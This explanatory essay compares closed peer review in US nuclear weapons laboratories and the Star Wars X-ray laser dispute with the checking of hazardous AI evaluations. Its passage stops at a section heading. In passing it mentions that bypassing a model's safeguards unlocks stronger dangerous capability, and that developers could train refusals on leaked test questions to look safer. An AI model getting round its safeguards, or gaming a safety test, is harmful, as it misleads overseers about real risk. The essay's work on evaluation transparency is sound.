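# How secret science is checked, and what it offers for hazardous AI evaluations

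## Why are claims about hazardous AI evaluations hard to check?

A hazardous evaluation tests whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. It is hazardous because its contents could also help such a person. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, often before a model's release. Many are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model by any method they can find. An uplift study compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine.

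*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), describes how companies cite the results of hazardous AI evaluations to support claims about how risky a new model is. But their reports often leave out basic details of how the tests worked. The reader gets a secret claim, meaning a technical conclusion announced to people who may not see all the evidence for it.

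Secret science is much older than AI. Nuclear weapons laboratories vouch for designs they cannot publish, biosecurity boards have judged manuscripts about dangerous viruses, and government cryptographers have issued standards without explaining every choice in them. In AI, it is mostly companies that withhold information, but the US government now does so too. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models*), and officials now classify some tests.

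### What testers withhold, and why

A tester can withhold the questions, the method (how the testers prompted the model, what tools it had, who graded the answers), the results, or the threshold, which is the score that would trigger an action such as delaying release. A company can publish a score to one decimal place without disclosing the threshold. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. According to the paper, when a company announces that outside red-teamers found no dangerous capability above the threshold, it almost never publishes the test protocol or the reasoning behind the threshold.

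The obvious reason to withhold details of these evaluations is that readers could misuse them. A worked question about altering a virus teaches something to anyone who reads it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, and it has long troubled dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends publishing the research question, the general method and one example question with certain details redacted. Full threat models and detailed methods would go only to trusted networks, and specific weaknesses in a model to even fewer people. The advice also depends on the result. Testers who find that a model has crossed a danger threshold may keep most of the detail private, so the public evidence is not a fair sample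 of what testers find.

A tester may also fear that test questions will leak into training data, so that a later model can score well from memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models, and further work showing that leakage inflates scores. On a hazardous test, leakage could also lower scores, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to refuse exactly those.

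Trade secrecy also makes these claims hard to check. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025), developers have commercial reasons to hide a model's architecture, its training methods and data, how it generates answers, and the details of its safeguards. Some of this information affects what a test result means. For example, an evaluator who does not know which version of the model was tested cannot tell whether the public will get the same one.

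The reason for secrecy matters because each one justifies excluding different people. Fear of misuse is not a reason to exclude a trustworthy virologist. Fear of leakage is a reason to exclude the developer, and trade secrecy is a reason to exclude the developer's rivals, who may be best able to find a mistake. A company that withholds everything for "safety" has not explained why nobody may see it.

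### Three legal forms of secrecy

Classification legally restricts information to people who have a government clearance and a need to know. In the US, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) limits it to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced, and requires an official to be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. Readers must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. The order forbids officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders have little way to tell whether officials comply. The rules for nuclear weapons design are stricter. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that the Atomic Energy Act classifies such information by default.

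Export controls legally require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad. *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, guidance from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, says that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. Research that scientists intend to publish is generally exempt, but the exemption generally doesn't cover research under publication restrictions. A company that keeps a biology test secret for safety may therefore lose the exemption that would have let a foreign specialist examine the test without a licence.

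Confidentiality agreements are private contracts that give an evaluator access but limit what the evaluator may say, sometimes including that the relationship exists. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the case of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for it, and the two organisations agreed to keep the partnership quiet until OpenAI announced its o3 model, with the FrontierMath score among the headline results. A promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. The mathematics did not require this secrecy, and readers lacked a fact they needed to judge the score.

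### What open science normally supplies

Experts review published findings, and other teams can try to replicate them by running the same procedure. Rivals who want to find mistakes can examine and criticize the findings without anyone's permission. The findings also stay on the record, so someone can correct them years later with better instruments.

| If testers withhold | Outsiders lose |
|---|---|
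| the questions | replication of the exact test, and expert review of the answer key and the topics covered |
| the method | replication, even by someone who holds the questions, and review of whether the testers tried hard enough to draw the capability out |
| the results | hostile criticism of the conclusion, and later correction, since nobody can compare the finding with events |
| the threshold | hostile criticism of the step from score to decision, including any charge that the company moved the line |

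Legal restrictions on sharing information make claims harder to check in different ways. Classified work can still get expert review, since governments employ experts, but hostile critics have to ask the people they are criticizing for access. Classification also slows correction. Under the 2009 US executive order on classification, the usual term is ten years, and officials may set a term of up to 25. Export controls limit who can review the work by nationality. Under a confidentiality agreement, a competent person may find an error and be unable to tell anyone.

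### Does the test measure what matters?

Even if a company withheld nothing, its tests might have poor construct validity, meaning that they might not measure what they are said to measure. A score on a proxy, such as a set of multiple-choice questions, may not show whether a model helps a real person do harm. Some developers acknowledge this. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on 408 four-option chemistry questions and adds that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate an operational chemical-weapons capability.

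Critics of benchmark culture in AI ethics had made the general argument years earlier. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compared tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that is supposed to hold everything in the world but is only a set of arbitrary rooms. Branford and Kraft extend the criticism to safety, arguing that a benchmark turns a limited technical performance into public evidence of something much larger. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) supports their criticism. It reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

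The best direct evidence on the biological case comes from a laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of the day, which they had chosen for their strong scores on biology benchmarks. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelling the steps a laboratory takes to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

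Computer-based tests gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology problems from about 5% to over 17%.

The laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, and a later pooled analysis put the likely effect at a 1.4-fold improvement per task, with a range from a modest harm to a 2.6-fold gain. The models also date from mid-2025 and are well behind current ones, so the trial is weak evidence about today's risk. It is fairly good evidence that results on written tests can differ from results at the bench, because it provided ground truth, an observation of the real outcome against which people can check a prediction or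 test. Hazardous evaluations nearly always lack this. The trial's ground truth was still partial, since the tasks were separate and simplified.

### An invented example

A hypothetical company reports that its new model correctly answered 38% of 200 hidden biology questions, compared with 45% for human experts, and concludes that the risk is low.

An outsider with only these figures can work out the sampling error, the amount by which the score might shift had the company happened to draw a different 200 questions of the same kind. For a proportion p and n questions it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.38 and n = 200 that comes to 0.034, or about 3.4 percentage points. The usual 95% range is roughly twice that on either side, so from about 31% to 45%, and the experts' score sits at its edge. The experts' figure has an error too. If it also rests on one attempt at each of 200 questions,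 the gap of 7 points carries an error of about 4.9, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time between equally able test-takers. "The model is worse than experts" is a plausible reading of these numbers and a long way from an established one. (Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests at all.)

The score alone doesn't show how much the model knows. If each question had four options, blind guessing would earn 25%, and 38% would be consistent with knowing the answer to only about one question in six. If the model had to write out its answers, 38% would indicate much more knowledge. Refusals could also lower the score. Suppose the company left the model's safeguards on and it declined 30 of the 200 questions. Its 76 correct answers would then be out of 170 attempted, or 45%, the same as the experts' score.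 Anyone who bypassed the safeguards would have access to this stronger model.

Now the company releases one sample question, with the name of the virus blacked out. The outsider learns the format, and a virologist can judge whether the question tests textbook recall or the practical know-how needed to make experiments work. But the company chose the sample, so it may not be representative. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state whether it is, but this helps only if the reader believes the statement.

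A specialist with the full set of questions can find wrong entries in the answer key, see which stages of an attack the questions miss, and search for items already on the public web. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that models can solve some tests built on genetic sequences from crude features such as sequence length, and only someone with the items can look for such shortcuts. Question-by-question results would also allow a more precise comparison between the model and the experts, because both took the same test. A specialist who also had access to the model could rerun the whole test with better prompting.

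None of this shows that the risk is low. The threat may be a novice, who could gain a lot from a model that performs worse than an expert, and the company never compared its model with novices. It also didn't say beforehand what score would count as reassuring. McCaslin and colleagues want companies to set such "rule in" and "rule out" scores before the test. A company that wants to keep its threshold private could still, before the test, publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that lets anyone who later sees the threshold check whether it has changed. This would show that the company didn't choose the threshold after seeing the results, but not that the threshold was a good one.

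### Five questions for every precedent

Nuclear weapons, virology and cryptography differ from AI in many ways, but the same five questions apply to any arrangement for checking a secret claim.

1. Who had access? A cleared reviewer is a person from outside a programme who may see its secrets in order to judge it. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with access inside an AI company comparable to that of its staff. Either might see the questions and never the method, so the title alone says little.
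2. Were they competent? A clearance is a judgement about trustworthiness. Checking a biological evaluation takes someone who knows the laboratory work and someone who knows how to get the most out of a model, and they are seldom the same person.
3. Were they independent? In closed peer review, qualified colleagues who all have access to the secret review the work, with no publication. They may understand it better than anyone alive and also share an employer with its author.
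4. What could they publish? Some reviewers may report dissent in full. Others must submit to prepublication review, the examination of a manuscript for dangerous content before it appears, and the examiner may be the very organisation they are criticising.
5. Was there ground truth? Weapons designers once had test explosions, and a cipher that someone breaks has plainly failed. The outcome that a hazardous evaluation tries to predict is an attack that nobody will stage, and a trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran is about as near to it as anyone can decently come.

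## How do nuclear weapons laboratories review work they cannot publish?

Until 1992, American weapons designers could check their work by detonating the device. The last US test, code-named Divider, took place underground in Nevada on September 23 of that year. Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts it as the country's 1,030th in *Developing the Annual Assessment* (2018). A moratorium on explosive testing followed, and the laboratories have since had to vouch for ageing weapons using computer simulations, partial experiments and a great deal of closed peer review.

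Much of what outsiders know about how the laboratories review this work comes from *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories. Congress ordered the study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Every member of the committee that wrote it held a security clearance, and the committee heard specific details in classified sessions.

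President Trump raised some doubt about the moratorium in autumn 2025, when he ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion over whether he meant explosions or tests of missiles. The moratorium was still in force in July 2026, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The report attributes this to a continuing official judgement that the country can be sure of its weapons without explosive tests.

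### What replaced the explosions

Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore, in California, design the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts, including the radar and the system that arms and fires the weapon. The government set up Livermore in 1952 to compete with Los Alamos and told it to pursue different designs. Livermore's first few designs, tested in 1953 and 1954, failed. During the Cold War the two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions, according to the National Academies. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, and mostly after a failed test. But in one case Los Alamos showed that a bomb-powered X-ray laser under development at Livermore was infeasible.

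The committee described a nuclear test as "in some sense the ultimate" peer review, and test results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. But tests were a crude check. Most involved only the nuclear package, not the whole warhead. A test showed whether a design worked, but not why, or how the same weapon would perform after decades in storage. The committee thought test explosions would have exposed few, if any, of the problems reviewers have found since 1992.

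The laboratories now use partial substitutes for nuclear tests. In a subcritical experiment, GAO explains, high explosives compress plutonium as they would in a weapon, but not enough to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Hydrodynamic experiments use a stand-in metal instead of plutonium. Engineers also examine weapons from the stockpile for signs of ageing. Simulations combine this evidence with records of old explosions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) runs three-dimensional simulations on El Capitan, which was the world's most powerful supercomputer when the laboratory unveiled it in 2024. Sandia lost much less than the other two laboratories when nuclear testing stopped in 1992, because it can still test its own components and fly whole warheads with a dummy nuclear package inside.

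The laboratories turn all this into a judgement with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. In its simplest form, it is a ratio, Q = M/U, where M is the margin between expected performance and the point of failure, and U is the uncertainty in that margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stage of the weapon needs at least 100 units of energy to work and the simulation predicts 130. The margin is 30. If the designers put the uncertainty at 10, Q is 3, which looks comfortable. If a reviewer then finds a source of error they overlooked, and the uncertainty rises to 25, Q falls to 1.2, although the weapon has not changed. Estimates of U rest heavily on expert judgement, so the committee thought the method depended strongly on peer review.

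Weapons scientists also have a closed literature. The historian Peter Westwick has described the classified journals and conferences through which the laboratories' staff exchanged secret results. Los Alamos keeps a classified library of tens of millions of records, including data from test shots, and much of it exists nowhere else. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*, the laboratory's coordinator for the annual assessment calls the library the starting point of each year's work. Because the records are kept, a later designer can correct earlier results, but only people with a clearance and a need to know can read them and notice a mistake.

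### Eight hundred reviews a year

Each laboratory told the committee that it took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews in a typical year, the National Academies reported. About half were wholly internal, with staff reviewing their own colleagues' work. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly half of the other reviews brought in outsiders only from elsewhere in the weapons complex, such as another laboratory or a production plant. The remainder included at least some people from outside the complex, such as military customers, academics or staff of the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

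The laboratories made these estimates themselves and counted differently. Only two of the three included work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics. Eight hundred reviews a year is more than three every working day, so most can't have been major inquiries. The committee described a range from casual consultations with colleagues to carefully managed reviews of high-stakes work, so the total is a poor guide to how thorough the reviews were.

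The committee defined a peer strictly, as a reviewer who is independent of the work but could have done it. By that standard, most members of the laboratories' external advisory boards are not peers, and neither are the cleared academics of JASON, a group that advises the government on secret technical questions. In the United States, the two design laboratories are therefore essentially each other's only full peers for the nuclear explosive package, and Sandia has no full peer.

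The laboratories also do not bring in outsiders for every problem. When an inspection of stockpile weapons turns up an anomaly, managers first decide how serious it might be. They may skip peer review if it is a minor one-off with an obvious remedy. If the impact or the remedy is unclear, colleagues in the same laboratory review it. Problems that could have a significant impact go to external reviewers. This saves effort, but it relies on the laboratory's own managers, who could misjudge how serious an anomaly is.

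### How a rival laboratory assesses a warhead

Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's work, and these reviews contribute to a yearly letter about the stockpile. President Clinton ordered an annual report on the stockpile in 1995, when he announced that the US would negotiate a permanent test ban, and Congress later made the report a legal requirement. Each laboratory director must assess the safety, reliability and performance of every weapon their laboratory is responsible for. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* also requires the director to state whether resolving any problem requires an underground nuclear test, and whether the scientific tools behind the assessment are adequate.

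In 2008 the directors of the two design laboratories and the NNSA created the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process, so that each director would have a second opinion. It works as follows:

1. The director responsible for a weapon specifies the issues that need an independent look.
2. The other laboratory forms a team. By law, such teams have access to the inspection records and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile.
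3. The team makes its own computer model of the weapon, with its own codes and methods, and simulates how the weapon would perform against the military's requirements.
4. The team reports directly to the director who asked.
5. That director's own designers respond, and the director draws on both the assessment and the response in writing the letter.

*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) gives the calendar at Los Alamos, where four Livermore teams assess the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads.

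| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The NNSA sends the director instructions for the year |
| February | The director appoints a red team, a group whose job is to attack the assessments |
| April | The Livermore teams give preliminary reports to the Los Alamos technical staff |
| July | The Livermore teams report to the deputy director for weapons; Los Alamos and Sandia issue a joint report on each weapon |
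| August | The Livermore teams brief the director; the red team submits its written report |
| By September 30 | The director signs the letter |
| December | The Livermore teams deliver their written reports |
| By February 1 | The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Defense and Energy departments, sends the letters to the President with a report from the two secretaries |
| By March 15 | The President forwards them to Congress |

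The Livermore teams' written reports arrive more than two months after the director has signed, so the director has to rely on the August briefing and whatever has been passed along from the preliminary reports.

Shalles also notes that the reporting process does not involve review between laboratories "per se", because the weapon reports summarise existing work without new calculations. The rival laboratory's teams make new calculations separately. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) nonetheless describes the 29th annual cycle as including "a formal comprehensive peer review" by Livermore and Los Alamos of each other's weapons, and the laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026) reports that the 30th also included a formal review.

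The National Academies committee liked this process, largely because little money depends on it. The results go to the director and don't determine anyone's funding, so the visiting team gains nothing by exaggerating a fault and the home team has less reason to hide one. Current and former directors told the committee that having no winner or loser was an important part of the process's success. Each laboratory also gets a working model of the other's weapons, which would save time in an emergency.

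The director chooses the issues and receives the answers, so a director who did not want to hear about a problem could leave it off the list. The law makes this harder, because the red team also reviews the independent evaluations and the letter must summarise the findings of both. According to Wallace, nobody can change the specifics of the letter once it has left Los Alamos, so officials in Washington can disagree with the director but can't edit the letter. These rules protect readers inside the government, but the public doesn't get the letter, because everything that goes to the President and Congress is classified. In 2018 the public instead got an article by Wallace in the laboratory's own magazine, which described the process and said that the deterrent was reliable.

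### Why the laboratories keep different physics models

Los Alamos and Livermore use different computer codes and, at the time of the committee's study, used different equations of state for plutonium. An equation of state describes how a material's pressure, density and temperature depend on one another. Experimenters can only partly reproduce the conditions plutonium passes through in a weapon. The two laboratories had developed their equations by fundamentally different approaches.

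This duplication is expensive and looks wasteful, but without it agreement between the laboratories would be much weaker evidence that they are right. Even with it, comparing results cannot reveal an error that both teams share. Suppose both teams estimate a quantity whose true value is T. Each estimate contains the team's own error, a for Los Alamos and b for Livermore, plus an error s that comes from whatever the teams share. Los Alamos gets T + s + a, and Livermore gets T + s + b. The difference is a − b, because the shared error cancels out. If T is 100, s is −15, a is 1 and b is −1, the teams get 86 and 84, which are close to each other but both about 15 too low.

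Using different models moves errors out of s and into a and b, where a comparison can find them. According to the committee, both laboratories tend to trust a result when teams with different assumptions and methods reach it, and they work out why when results differ. This reasoning applies to the code as well as the physics. Programmers must choose numerical methods to turn an equation into software, no choice is uniquely right, and a result can come from the choice of method rather than from the equation.

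Even so, the two laboratories rely on the same record of old explosions and answer to the same agency. By 2015 many staff and managers were moving between them, and the Department of Energy and others were encouraging them to cooperate, including by sharing codes and methods of analysis. Some observers worried that this would compromise the laboratories' independence. The committee asked the directors to watch who sat on review panels, and recommended that the laboratories keep separate design capabilities with different methods. It accepted that this would cost more but judged that the benefits would probably outweigh the cost.

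Hazardous AI evaluations that copy this arrangement will have the same problem. An outside evaluator who reruns a company's test with the company's questions and answer key can catch scoring mistakes, but will repeat any flaw in the questions.

### Full duplication, red teams and Sandia's assessors

In 1996 and 1997 the laboratories tried a more thorough review, a "dual revalidation" of the W76, a Navy missile warhead. One team came from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque site, the other from Livermore and Sandia's Livermore site. Each team independently reviewed the warhead's design, test history and inspection records to judge whether it still met its military requirements and which parts needed replacement. The teams were not fully separate, because both Sandia groups drew their component specialists mainly from Albuquerque. The revalidation was still the first intensive peer review of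 a whole weapon after the moratorium, and it helped shape the later procedure for extending warheads' lives.

The laboratories didn't repeat the W76 review. They moved to smaller, less formal reviews that people in the system thought less cumbersome, including the rival-laboratory process of 2008. That process costs less, but the director now specifies which issues to examine, whereas the W76 teams had to examine the entire weapon.

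In 2001 Livermore took over the refurbishment of the W80 cruise missile warhead, which Los Alamos had designed. Livermore's engineers had to understand the design thoroughly before changing anything, and they had a strong reason to find its faults because they would be answerable for the weapon. The transfer therefore served as a check on the original design, although it was not formally a review. Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work several times.

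The law has required red teams since 2003. Each laboratory's red team must include experts from the other two laboratories. Its members challenge the assumptions of the design team and of any independent evaluation, then report to the director. At Los Alamos, they read drafts, interview managers and staff, and take part in the director's briefings. They do not build a second model of the weapon, so they are better placed to find weak arguments than errors in the equations.

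Sandia has no American counterpart of similar depth, so it uses some of its own staff as reviewers. Its Independent Surety Assessment team examines the safety, security and reliability of Sandia's systems in the stockpile. The team reports to the laboratory director and is separate from the groups whose work it reviews. Its members are Sandia specialists who serve for up to three years. The committee noted that the team had no members from outside Sandia. Reviewers may be lenient towards colleagues they will later work with again, though the committee did not report that this had happened.

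Each year a group of retired weapons scientists and officers also advises the head of US Strategic Command, the customer for the weapons, who writes a separate letter. The group's advice doesn't pass through a laboratory director. The committee did not consider the group's work deep enough to be true peer review, but credited it with identifying areas that needed more research or closer inspection.

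### What reviewers from elsewhere found

The laboratories gave the committee several examples of valuable outside review. In one, Sandia staff had made a mathematical error about a safety signal in the system that arms and fires a weapon. In-house reviews missed the error, but a reviewer from the UK's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

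Another concerned the ageing of plutonium. A warhead's hollow plutonium core, called the pit, may change over the decades in ways that affect the explosion. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how worrying this was, and each was designing experiments. Someone with a background in nuclear fuel and no weapons experience suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted, and it improved the understanding of ageing.

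For the plutonium equation of state, the useful outsider was the rival laboratory. The two laboratories intensively compared where each one's approach fitted the data and where it did not. They resolved some long-standing differences and reduced the uncertainty in their simulations. But each time they settle a disagreement by adopting a common view, they lose a difference that could help them catch later errors.

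The first two cases suggest that a useful reviewer need not be a peer as the committee defines one, since neither newcomer could have done the whole job under review. The National Academies concluded that a group of only insiders may be too close to a technology to see its subtle weaknesses. The three examples show that people with years of experience and full access can overlook a mathematical mistake, but three examples chosen by the laboratories can't show how often newcomers help.

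Finding a fault also does not guarantee that it will be fixed. In one Sandia case, reviewers noticed that a component was deteriorating, but their results were not solid enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases the Air Force or the Navy did not act on a recommendation, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was a design study of the 2000s. The government wanted a highly reliable warhead that had better safety and security features, was fairly easy to manufacture, and could be certified by the laboratories without a nuclear test. Two teams, one led by Los Alamos and the other by Livermore, produced competing designs. Each team then criticised the other's design in a large meeting attended by staff from the NNSA and the Department of Defense, which would choose between the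 designs.

The criticism substantially improved both designs. But it came early in the process and in front of an audience with money to award. The committee found deep-seated bad feeling between the laboratories, and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted in 2015. Congress had cancelled the programme before either team could build a prototype. The committee's co-chairs, Peercy and Dahlburg (2016), told Congress that the exercise had been flawed in execution and "a set-back to inter-laboratory cooperation".

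The committee mainly wanted to change the order of the process. The NNSA would write down the requirements and selection criteria before work began. Experts from each laboratory would then criticise the other's design in a technical review, and the designers could respond, before anyone presented results to the NNSA or the military.

Rivalry alone doesn't explain the damage, since the same laboratories had competed fiercely throughout the Cold War and the committee credited that competition with much of the stockpile's quality. A likely difference is that winning designs then went on to prototypes and test explosions, so a team that had lost an argument could still see which side had been right. In the later study, the only result available was the customer's choice, so each team had good reason to care about the impression it made.

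### What the committee criticised, and what it could not see

The committee called peer review at all three laboratories "healthy and robust", and most of its criticisms were modest. Los Alamos and Livermore had formal written procedures for their major reviews, such as the red teams and the work on extending a warhead's life. For other reviews, they had no written guidance on when to hold one, who should take part or what to do with the findings. The gap matters more in secret work, because someone who arrives years later can't look up a published exchange to learn why reviewers accepted a result. Sandia had just finished writing guidance that called for broad use of outside experts, but the committee found that outsiders took part in its component reviews only occasionally.

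The committee also looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem and reported no clear examples, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Sandia's in-house reviewers had missed the mathematical error that the British visitor caught, so the committee was evidently thinking of errors that got past everyone. Without test explosions, such an error in the nuclear package might never be discovered. The laboratories also chose the speakers and arranged the topics for the committee's visits, in response to questions the committee had sent ahead. The NNSA paid for the study, and one committee member had retired from Los Alamos. None of this suggests bad faith, and the co-chairs said that the NNSA had made a special effort to supply full information. But the committee was judging how the laboratories review their work, and had no independent measure of how often the reviewers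 were right.

Reviews rarely led to major course corrections, and the committee gave two explanations. First, the design teams are good and usually get things right. Second, much of the benefit comes before the review begins, because designers who know that experts will question them recalculate everything and notice their own mistakes. Both explanations are plausible but hard to check, since a laboratory with timid reviewers would also report few major corrections.

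The committee worried most about losing experience. It highly valued people who had watched a test contradict a confident prediction, and in 2015 it expected that within about a decade the two design laboratories would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of weapons design or testing. That decade has now passed, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that about 70 percent of its staff have worked there for less than ten years, although that figure covers the whole workforce and not just weapons designers.

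To give younger designers some practical experience, the committee proposed regular competitions, perhaps every five years, in which teams from the laboratories would design a nuclear device, build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would never enter the stockpile. The committee expected that some critics might see the competitions as an aggressive step that would let the United States produce new weapons at short notice and so contribute to another arms race.

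## When has scientific review inside a secret programme gone wrong?

The bomb-powered X-ray laser that Los Alamos showed to be infeasible also caused a long dispute inside Livermore, the laboratory developing it. Much of the dispute was about what two of Livermore's best-known scientists were telling the White House. Outsiders can follow the dispute mainly because someone leaked a personnel grievance in 1987 and Congress's auditors then reviewed the laboratory's files.

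The laser became politically important in March 1983, when President Reagan called for a defence against Soviet missiles, an effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Edward Teller, who founded Livermore and was known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser in Washington with his colleague Lowell Wood. Roy Woodruff was the associate director responsible for the programme until October 1985, and Roger Batzel was the laboratory's director.

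### What the underground tests measured

According to Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser*, the scheme that leaked to the trade press in 1981 would have used one bomb in space to power about 50 thin rods, each aimed at a different missile. X-rays from the explosion would excite the atoms in each rod, and the rod would release that energy as a narrow X-ray beam just before the blast destroyed it.

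A device can be a real laser and still be too dim to work as a weapon. Its brightness is the power in the beam divided by the solid angle the beam spreads into, or B = P/Ω. A target at distance R receives an intensity of B/R², so a beam must be a hundred times brighter to deliver the same intensity to a missile ten times farther away.

Livermore first tried the idea in an underground explosion in 1978, but equipment failed and nobody got the measurements. In November 1980 the Dauphin test succeeded with two different designs. The sensors failed in the next test, three days after Reagan's speech, but the Romano test went well in December 1983.

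The power reading turned out to be unreliable. The Department of Energy, which funded the laboratory, told Congress that the pulse was so intense that it interacted strongly with the measuring device. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reproduces the department's answer. If the device reads three times too high, the figure for the brightness, B, is also three times too high.

GAO credited Livermore's own scientists, who had begun to doubt some of the data while analysing it. Later accounts name George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist who warned in a memo that the instrument's beryllium reflectors would also glow when the bomb heated them. Unless someone calibrated the reflectors separately, nobody could tell how much of the signal came from the laser. Los Alamos physicists later calibrated them in their own test and found that Maenchen was right. These accounts date the memo to soon after Romano,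 so the reviewers may have taken well over a year to settle the point.

Livermore presented results to the missile-defence office in June 1985 and corrected them in July. In December 1985, the Goldstone test showed that the beam was dimmer than scientists had believed. GAO agreed with the Department of Energy that the instruments had no "design flaw" as such, but could not give its reasons in an unclassified report.

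GAO also interviewed every critic named in a November 1985 newspaper article. All were participants or peer reviewers, and none doubted that the device had worked as a laser. Livermore's technical record is still secret, according to *X-ray lasers*, a 2021 history by Nilsen, one of the laboratory's scientists. The best outside evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where weapons scientists set out to learn whether a laser like the one in the 1981 press report was feasible. Their 1997 article, which Nilsen cites, describes X-ray lasers that they powered with nuclear explosions in 1987. This is good evidence that such a laser can work, but it does not confirm Livermore's figures for its own laser.

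### What officials heard

Six days after the Romano test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He reported that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff wanted to say "solid qualitative agreement", a looser match, and thought that critical physics experiments had to come before any engineering. According to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), the main public source on this letter and the later ones, scientists had no agreed number, such as 80 percent, at which a match became quantitative.

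In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that a single device the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur existed mainly as theory, and Livermore had not tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff called such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely" in a letter he never sent.

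In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Woodruff objected to the figures Wood gave for the laser's energy and efficiency. Those figures came from the measurements that Livermore corrected that summer. The efficiency figure also had poor construct validity as evidence about a weapon. It described a single beam, so even a correct figure would not have shown that a weapon was possible.

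Woodruff managed to reach some of these officials but not others:

| Official | Woodruff's written correction | What else he managed |
|---|---|---|
| Keyworth | He drafted a letter, but Batzel preferred that he not send it | A memo on the programme's status and a brief meeting |
| Nitze | He drafted a letter, but Batzel preferred that he not send it | A two-hour briefing, partly about Teller's letter, at which he left no document |
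| McFarlane | None, because he assumed Batzel would object | A meeting with two National Security Council staff, at which the laser did not come up |
| Casey | GAO mentions none | No meeting with Casey, but he gave his views to most of the others who had copies of the briefing |

Woodruff gave up his post in October 1985. In 1987 he filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory. He wrote that staying on would have lent his technical credibility to Teller's and Wood's statements. He also wrote that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no visible work.

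An unknown person mailed the grievance to the Southern California Federation of Scientists, whose members mostly opposed the missile-defence programme. The Los Angeles Times reported it that October in *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987). Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate" and would not tell the newspaper which statements were wrong, because the details were "legitimately classified". The federation's co-chair, Plotkin (1988), wrote that the release had gone ahead over his "strenuous objections".

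### The laboratory's defence and the auditors' findings

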